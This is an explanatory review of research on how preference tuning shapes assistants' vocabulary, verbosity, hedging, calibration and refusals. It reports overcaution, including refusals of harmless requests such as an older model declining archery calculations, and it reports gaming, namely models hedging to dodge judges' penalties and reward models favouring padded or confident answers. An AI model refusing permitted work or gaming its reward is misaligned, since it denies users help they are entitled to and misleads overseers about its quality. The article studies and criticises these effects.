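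Assistants could have converged because developers' reward models favour the same answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models can give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would push an assistant towards one of them for no good reason. However, correlations usually fall when researchers look only at items with similar ratings, so this result was likely whether or not the reward models were at fault. It also doesn't show that different reward models favour the same answer, which the explanation requires.

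### How one habit spread

Preference tuning can also give a model a habit that competing models don't have. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The words appeared in metaphors. A model might call a software fault a little goblin, for example.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that a setting called "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

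OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for answers in the right style, which unintentionally favored the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without them. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions.

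OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the playful answers happen to contain a creature metaphor.
3. Training makes such metaphors more common in the model's rollouts, which are the answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers reuse some of the rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from these examples to produce the metaphors even more readily.

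Step 4 matters because an SFT example may carry no trace of the reward that shaped it. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding agent Codex not to mention them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

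The habit seems to have stayed rare in ordinary chats. A blog post, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. A forum post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of GPT models with simple one-message chats. OpenAI also reconstructed its account of the loop from usage figures and training data. A stricter test would have repeated the training without the reward and changed nothing else.

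Still, the case shows that a model's habits don't reliably reflect what its users asked for. A reward meant for a small group of users affected answers to people who had never chosen that personality, and it made OpenAI's models less like their competitors. Habits could also spread this way between rival models, making them more alike, if one developer trains on another's answers. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used SFT examples written by models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

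### Words that many models overuse

Other verbal habits are common to many models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that every model it tested used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Human poets also use "light" often, so the shared habit may come partly from the text all these models learned from.

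The best-studied examples come from scientific prose, where assistants became notorious for overusing "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025) compared models and found results consistent with a role for RLHF, though their raters seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words. For a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's.

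They then tested whether raters like the words the tuned model uses especially often. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. For each rating, a participant chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings that passed the quality checks, participants chose the abstract with many of these words 52.4% of the time.

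That lead is about as narrow as the mugging joke's lead over the decaf joke, and optimizing the reward could magnify it in the same way. A preference too slight for the raters to notice could therefore become an obvious habit in the assistant's answers.

However, the preference is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a true 50/50 split is quite possible. Also, when the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time.

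Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families. For each word, they found the share of 50-word passages containing it in human text (*H*), base-model text (*B*) and tuned-model text (*I*), and calculated

min(*I* − *H*, *I* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*)

If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of base-model passages and 20% of tuned-model passages, its score is the 8-point increase from base to tuned minus the 2-point increase from human to base, or 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes any overuse that the base model already had. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" scored highly on average across the six families. But the base models overused "suggest" by 9.6 points and the tuned models by 9.3, so tuning can't be the cause.

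In a companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (2026), Ming, Hernandez and Juzek found that the overall shift was larger in the tuned model than in the base model for all six families, by a factor of 1.19 for Llama and 1.73 for Falcon. This is good evidence that post-training gives models from different developers some of the same vocabulary, but much weaker evidence about preference data. Although both papers describe a preference-stage shift, they compare base models with finished assistants, so SFT could be responsible for any of it. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning. Juzek and colleagues suggest checking whether the same words stand out in OLMo's public instruction and preference data.

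The shared vocabulary may extend beyond English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes another comparison by Juzek, in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. The Korean study suggests that if these preferences come from tuning, and the tuning data are mostly English, models might overuse translations of the same English words in other languages.

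## Verbosity on questions that need a short answer

To measure verbosity, researchers have to decide how long an answer needs to be. That would be hard for an email to a landlord, but for a closed question such as "Who wrote 1984?" most people would agree that a name is enough.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 English prompts of this kind. For each prompt they wrote a reference answer, the shortest one that was still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. A model's score on the prompt is its excess length in characters:

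excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the reference answer)

The reference answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, an excess of 12. "George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Arthur Blair, wrote 1984, which came out in 1949." has 89, an excess of 76. The added details are true, but the user asked only for the name.

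The definition works less well for "What is the largest desert in the world?" Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica, explained that scientists define a desert by its low precipitation, gave the area, and then listed the three largest deserts. The explanation is useful because someone who expected the Sahara might think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake. The list adds much less, but both count equally toward the score. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, but the choice is still somewhat arbitrary. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the paper gives the reference answer as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. An excess of 20 or 30 characters therefore means very little, but an excess of several hundred is probably padding.

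Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger in diameter. YapBench doesn't check accuracy, so it penalizes that sentence no more than a true one of the same length.

### Results for 76 assistants

The prompts fall into three classes. Sixty are unclear inputs, such as "help", "42" or a row of smileys, that need only a short request for clarification. 126 are factual questions, and 118 are requests for one line of code or a single command. Borisov and colleagues took each model's median excess in each class and averaged the three medians.

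| Model | Unclear input | Facts | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

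GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 entries, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. GPT-5.2 came ninth. (Some models have two entries, one with reasoning switched on.)

The averages overstate how verbose some newer models are on simple facts. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on factual questions. GPT-5.2's median excess on these questions was only 13.5 characters, or about two words, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Most of the difference between their averages comes from unclear inputs, where GPT-5.2 tended to guess at a meaning. When the input was "42", for example, it referred to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* before asking what the user wanted.

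These are some of the better models, though. The median entry of the 76 had an excess of 127 characters (about 20 words) on facts, 190 on unclear inputs and 461 on one-line code. Some of the extra text is caveats, but for code it is mostly headings, explanations and repeated snippets. Asked for the Git command that shows a project's state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, an explanation, sample output and several variations.

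Borisov and colleagues suggest that newer models tend to be more verbose. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and average excess was 0.21, so date would account for only about 4% of the variation. If the models were independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in nine. This is very weak evidence of a trend, and the published table stops at models from late 2025.

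The test conditions also differ from everyday use. Borisov and colleagues sent the prompts through a programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Consumer apps normally have one, which can make answers longer or shorter.

YapBench shows that many assistants are verbose, but it can't isolate the cause because all 76 entries are finished assistants, with no base models for comparison. It also can't show whether verbosity is worst on easy prompts, because it has no difficult ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained with RLHF, and its low score suggests that preference tuning doesn't always produce padded answers.

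### Length before and after RLHF

An older experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF with PPO to 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already been through SFT. Answers became longer with all three sets of preference data they used.

| Preference data | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after PPO | Reward gain not due to length |
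|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, judged by people | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions, ranked by upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations, with synthetic preferences | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. On the web questions, PPO answers scored hardly better than SFT answers of the same length, so nearly all the gain in reward came from writing more. The technical answers had less room to get longer because the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

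Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length, regardless of content. Rewarding length alone reproduced almost all the measured benefit of RLHF. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for answers trained with the real reward models.

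The judges seem to have considered more than length. On web questions, the model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the ordinary PPO model, and did nearly as well. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, so training for length must have changed the content too. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which left adding detail as the easier way to reach the target.

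The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. A slight preference for one coffee joke can similarly become a near-certainty, but here some of the magnification happened in the reward model, before PPO began. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty, which should limit magnification during PPO, cut the web answers from 230 tokens to 120 but made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

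The experiment is good evidence that preference tuning lengthened these models' answers, but weaker evidence that it made them verbose. The web questions needed explanations, so some of the additional 130 tokens may have been useful.

### Calculating what the question already says

In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) used questions on which extra work could hardly help. They took primary-school mathematics problems and replaced the final question with one whose answer was a number already in the text. In one problem from the resulting dataset, GSM8K-Zero, John has been writing for 20 years and publishes a book every two months, and the question is how many years he has been writing. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant calculated his number of books and his income, then answered 10.

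Chiang and Lee counted an answer as redundant if it contained any arithmetic. By that measure, 11.7% of GPT-4's answers were redundant, 47.1% of ChatGPT's, 74.7% of Claude 2's and 80.3% of the largest Llama 2 assistant's. The Llama model was right 87.7% of the time when it did no arithmetic and only 46.3% when it did. That comparison exaggerates the harm if the model calculated more often on questions it was already likely to get wrong. About 15% of the questions were also faulty.

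In a second test, Chiang and Lee added a sentence telling the models they could skip the steps if the question was simple enough. The Llama model's redundancy fell to 54.4%, and its accuracy on all questions rose from 54.5% to 73.3%. Claude 2's redundancy also fell, to 40.7%, but its accuracy stayed at about 88%. So the needless arithmetic probably caused many of Llama's errors but few of Claude's.

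Chiang and Lee suspected that the reward models caused this verbosity. Since they had no access to the ones behind these assistants, they used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as substitutes and asked them to choose between a long answer and "The answer is" followed by the correct number. In the about 100 pairs where the long answer was wrong, GPT-4 chose the short, correct answer 61% of the time and the long one 34% of the time, while ChatGPT consistently chose the long one.

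If real reward models behaved similarly, they would push an assistant towards needless calculation. But SFT is an equally plausible cause. Its examples often include worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a model that imitates them may write out steps for any question that resembles one. Chiang and Lee tested only finished assistants, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

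### Newer judges often differ

These findings are from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score the padded version above the incorrect answer as often as it scored the shorter correct answer above it.

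| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model did no better than chance when the answers were about the same length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was much longer. Padding a correct answer made the four newer models more likely to score it below a wrong one. The paper treats this as overcorrection by developers who had selected training data to discourage verbosity. The "concise" answers were still 171 words long, so the test can't show how these models would score "George Orwell" against a paragraph about him.

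On RewardBench 2, a broader collection of prompts and answers, the newer models' rewards still rose with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model. But those figures pool different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the five models' correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

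Chat models used as judges also vary in how much they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12, a net difference of six pairs. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

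*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a broader, multilingual test of judge models, still finds a preference for longer answers on balance. When the judges picked a winner where human annotators had called a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Llama 3.3 70B was again among the judges that favoured length most, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured it slightly less than people did. Developers now have to test a particular judge to know whether it will encourage long answers.

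Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward is a simple remedy, but it can cause other problems. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers. The model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that need only short answers, though not on a multiple-choice test. The same training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged.

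### Correcting a score for length

Length bias also affects the scores researchers use to compare assistants. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, reports how often a judge model prefers an assistant's answers to those of a baseline model across 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline, a version of GPT-4, with prompts asking for more or less detail. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

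Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, written σ in the DPO formula, turns the sum into a probability. The model term represents how good the assistant is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a fitted weight multiplied by

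tanh((assistant's length − baseline's length) / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to zero and extra length contributes 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is about 65% with the length term and 50% without it.

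The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

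Length control removes an unfair advantage for long answers, but it doesn't penalise verbosity. It estimates how an assistant would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which averaged 2,049 characters, not if they were as short as each question allowed. It wouldn't lower the score of an assistant that wrote several paragraphs about George Orwell if the baseline did the same. The correction is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length, and argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. The correction applies only to the benchmark score, so a reward model used in training keeps whatever bias it has.

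### How often people choose the concise answer

Reward models learned to favour length partly because people often choose the fuller answer. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analysed 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. They gave GPT-4o each question, both answers and the user's choice, and asked it to infer the reasons for the choice, usually two per vote. Thoroughness was an inferred reason in 39.2% of the votes and concision in 15.3%.

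The 15% figure doesn't measure how many people like short answers, because the voters never gave their reasons and GPT-4o could infer a preference for concision only when the winning answer was the more concise of the two. If both answers to a simple question were padded, a user who wanted a one-word answer couldn't vote for one. GPT-4o's inferred reasons do seem plausible to people, since 50 human raters who saw the same votes agreed with them about 70% of the time.

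GPT-4o attributed votes to concision most often in general knowledge and sports, where many questions presumably have short answers, and to thoroughness most often in politics and in food and agriculture. People seem to want different lengths for different requests, so a reward model that learns only an average preference for detail will probably give too much of it to someone who asks who wrote *1984*. Among the votes attributed to concision, GPT-3.5 ranked first and GPT-4, the best model overall, ranked third, which fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's low excess on YapBench.

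Vodrahalli and colleagues also trained two small assistants with DPO on half of the votes for concision (about 1,400 comparisons) and report that answers became 60% shorter. They scored the answers for concision but not for whether they still contained enough information, so some may have become too short. But the result shows that preference tuning doesn't inherently lengthen answers, since the same kind of training on a different selection of votes from the same website made them much shorter.

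## Hedging, caveats and needless refusals

The evidence on hedging is more mixed than the evidence on length. Some preference tuning makes a model's wording more cautious, but several studies find that tuned models are more confident in their answers than base models, even when those answers are wrong. The same model can show both effects, because it can word an answer cautiously while having high confidence in it.

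### Four kinds of caution

When people complain that an assistant hedges, they may have any of these in mind:

- **Real uncertainty.** Asked on Monday whether it will rain on Saturday's barbecue, the assistant says "probably not, but the forecast could still change". The user learns something from the hedge.
- **A stock caveat.** Someone asks for a stretch for a stiff neck and gets one, followed by advice to consult a healthcare professional before starting any exercise.
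- **A both-sides answer.** "Should I call my black cat Soot or Olive?" produces a paragraph on the charms of each name and the conclusion that it depends on personal taste.
- **A needless refusal.** The assistant won't write a teasing limerick for a friend's 40th birthday, because jokes about age can be hurtful.

A program that searches for words like "might" and "perhaps" would find the hedge about the weather but could easily miss the answer about the cat and the refused limerick, so researchers need separate measures. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, uses one scale for hedging and another for refusal on political prompts. It also notes that a direct answer to a political question could arguably deserve the lower score, though few people would say the same of a direct answer about what to name a cat.

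Models can also add caveats regardless of who is asking. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia. Users who claimed to be physicians or researchers got no fewer safety caveats than anonymous users. Keeping the caveats is defensible for bleach, since the model can't check the user's claim, but it would be tiresome for a physiotherapist asking about neck stretches.

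### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers can measure confidence using the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate

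ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 trivia questions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then answers 40 more with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

A model can hedge more and still be overconfident. For example, an assistant might get 70 of 100 questions right both before and after tuning. Before tuning, it says "I think" in 20 answers, 15 of which are wrong. After tuning, it says "I think" in all 100, so the phrase no longer helps readers spot the wrong answers. If the tuned assistant also gives each answer a 95% probability of being correct, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

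Text-davinci-002 came close to this when asked whether bugs are real. It was almost certain to give the same noncommittal reply.

### Judges who reward hedges

The most direct evidence that preference tuning adds hedges comes from a model that answers questions about images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, with DPO on pairs of answers that GPT-4V had rated. They then counted the answers that contained at least one hedge on three benchmarks that test for claims an image doesn't support.

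| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% |

The total number of hedging phrases rose 2.3-fold. This count doesn't adjust for answer length, and longer answers have more room for hedges. It also includes words such as "indicating", "slightly" and "relatively", which don't always express doubt.

The hedging habit may have come from the training pairs. Among pairs of similar length, 60.6% of the preferred answers and 55.5% of the rejected ones contained a hedge, and the preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedges in total. DPO seems to have magnified this moderate difference. When Liang and colleagues relabelled the data with a score for how well the image supported each answer, preferred and rejected answers had almost equal numbers of hedges (a ratio of 1.02), so the extra hedges in the original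 preferred answers probably reflected the judge's taste.

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues added hedges to 96 answers without changing their claims. For example, "No one is sitting on the bench" became "no one appears to be sitting on the bench". Three newer judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored the rewrites 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. However, the rewrites also had a formal opening and a sentence of filler, so hedging may not explain the whole increase. The number of answers each judge marked as containing an unsupported claim changed by only one to three.

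A model can also use hedging to game a judge that penalises false claims, because "there may be a dog" is harder to fault than "there is a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method for image captions that includes a safeguard against systematic hedging. Longer captions are allowed more hedges, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value.

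This probably carries over only partly to text chat. Hedging should raise a model's score most when the judge punishes errors but can't easily check the claim, as with an unclear object in a photograph or advice about a user's sister. It should help much less with "What is the capital of Australia?", because the judge knows the answer and "it appears to be Canberra" sounds odd. The study by Liang and colleagues shows that preference tuning can teach a model to hedge, but not that the judges used for text assistants reward hedging. Several tests of text models suggest that these judges reward confidence.

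### Judges who reward confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that tuning harms their calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 provided the best-known early example. The 2026 paper partly blames benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

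For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When prompts asked for explanations or expressions of certainty, 20% of answers included phrases like "I'm confident" and 14% included phrases like "I'm not sure". Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong. The researchers traced the overconfidence largely to RLHF, and found that the people who compared answers for preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

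In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models have the same bias. They made two copies of an answer, gave one a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other a score of 0 to 3, and compared the rewards. The reward model ArmoRM gave the more confident copy a higher reward 97% of the time for good answers and 87% of the time for bad ones. Tulu 2, a DPO-trained model that can also score answers, did so about 60% of the time for both good and bad answers.

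The bias toward high confidence scores could override quality. ArmoRM rated the worse answer of a pair higher 8% of the time when neither answer had a confidence score, and 59% of the time when the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score. The effect seems to reach the finished models. On common-sense questions, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated high confidence, while their SFT versions gave a wider range of scores. However, a number at the end of an answer isn't quite the same as a hedge like "I think".

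More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their tuned versions on a large multiple-choice test. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat format, to find out whether the format was to blame. These are the averages over the six pairs:

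| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 0.220 |

Tuning therefore caused most of the increase, though it also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. The size of the increase varied by model. In chat format, the largest Llama model went from 0.057 to 0.109 and the smallest Gemma model from 0.062 to 0.421. Asking the tuned models to state their confidence as a percentage or in words did not remove the gap with the base models. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it came from the user, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked.

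That comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, however, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Tülu 3 model after each training stage. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
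|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.1% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors became 13.7 times as common. Much of that increase occurred because the model was near-certain 4.2 times as often, usually about correct answers. But its near-certain answers also became 3.3 times as likely to be wrong, and every stage contributed to this. The threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because a three-token answer averaging 0.95 per token has an overall probability of only 0.86. Even so, an error rate of 13.5% would be well calibrated only if nearly all the near-certain answers were close to the threshold.

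The exact multiples are unreliable because different tables in the paper imply 23, 38 and 63 near-certain errors for what appears to be the same base model. But the number rises after tuning in every table.

The overconfidence is closely related to the loss of variety. A base model that lacks reliable information about where an obscure footballer was born may give a different town each time, which is a sign that the answers are guesses. If a tuned model gives the same wrong town every time, it has lost both variety and calibration. Huang and colleagues resampled near-certain errors from a tuned Mistral model at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% persisted.

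For text models, overconfidence is therefore the better-supported effect. Tuning may also add cautious wording on some requests, but none of these text studies counted hedges in everyday conversations before and after preference tuning. The image study did count hedges before and after tuning, but it didn't test whether the model had become better calibrated.

### Whether hedges mark the wrong answers

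A useful hedge would appear mainly on wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues tested this with 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was correct and how uncertain it sounded.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Hedging was therefore only a very weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models' AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer sounds less certain than a random right one, with ties counting as half.

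When a question left out its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they usually answered as if nothing were missing, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. They hedged in 27.3% of these wrong answers and in 22.3% of the wrong answers to clear questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption about the missing subject or pointed out that it was missing.

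Two details of the method probably lowered the hedging rates. The instructions called for accurate and concise answers, and the raters counted "likely" and "generally" as unhedged. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether tuning made their hedges less informative. But it does show that users can't take plain wording as a sign that the model knows the answer.

### Refusing harmless requests

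Preference tuning can make needless refusals more or less common, as two studies of safety training show. One, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 11%, close to the base model's, and the models still refused every harmful prompt. But this came with poor language, and 94% to 95% of refusals were rated low in quality. The paper concludes that the models learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

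*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found less consistent results. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, DPO lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7%, but refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 92.4% to 89.5%. Two Llama runs with much the same training refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts after DPO. The runs were labelled as using different orders of the training examples, but the researchers didn't control the actual order and ran each version only once, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

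### How OpenAI cut back the caveats

In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model, aiming to make it refuse less often, drop moralising introductions and give fewer unnecessary caveats. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says users had complained that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could have answered safely and sometimes sounded preachy.

OpenAI illustrates the change with a request for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario". The reply from GPT-5.2 Instant began with "Yes", then ruled out calculations for hitting a real target on the grounds that they could make a weapon more effective. It offered fictional numbers or a simulator for a game instead, gave the standard formula for a projectile's range, and ended by asking whether the user was interested in a game, a story, physics or real archery.

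GPT-5.3 Instant responded with an offer to help and questions about the bow, the arrow, the distance and the wind. It gave the same formula with a worked example, in which an arrow shot at about 91 metres per second travels 845 metres without air resistance. It also included a caveat that an archer needs, that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres.

The older model withheld almost nothing by refusing, since anyone could have put an arrow's speed into the formula it supplied. The refusal mainly gave the user a long introduction about safety. The newer answer is more direct but still includes a request for a long list of details.

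Another of OpenAI's examples is less convincing. When asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring the user that they weren't broken. OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant skips this unnecessary reassurance, but the new model's answer also opens by assuring the user that the problem isn't usually that something is wrong with them, and later adds that it isn't a personal failure. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are better evidence of what it was aiming for than of how often it succeeded.

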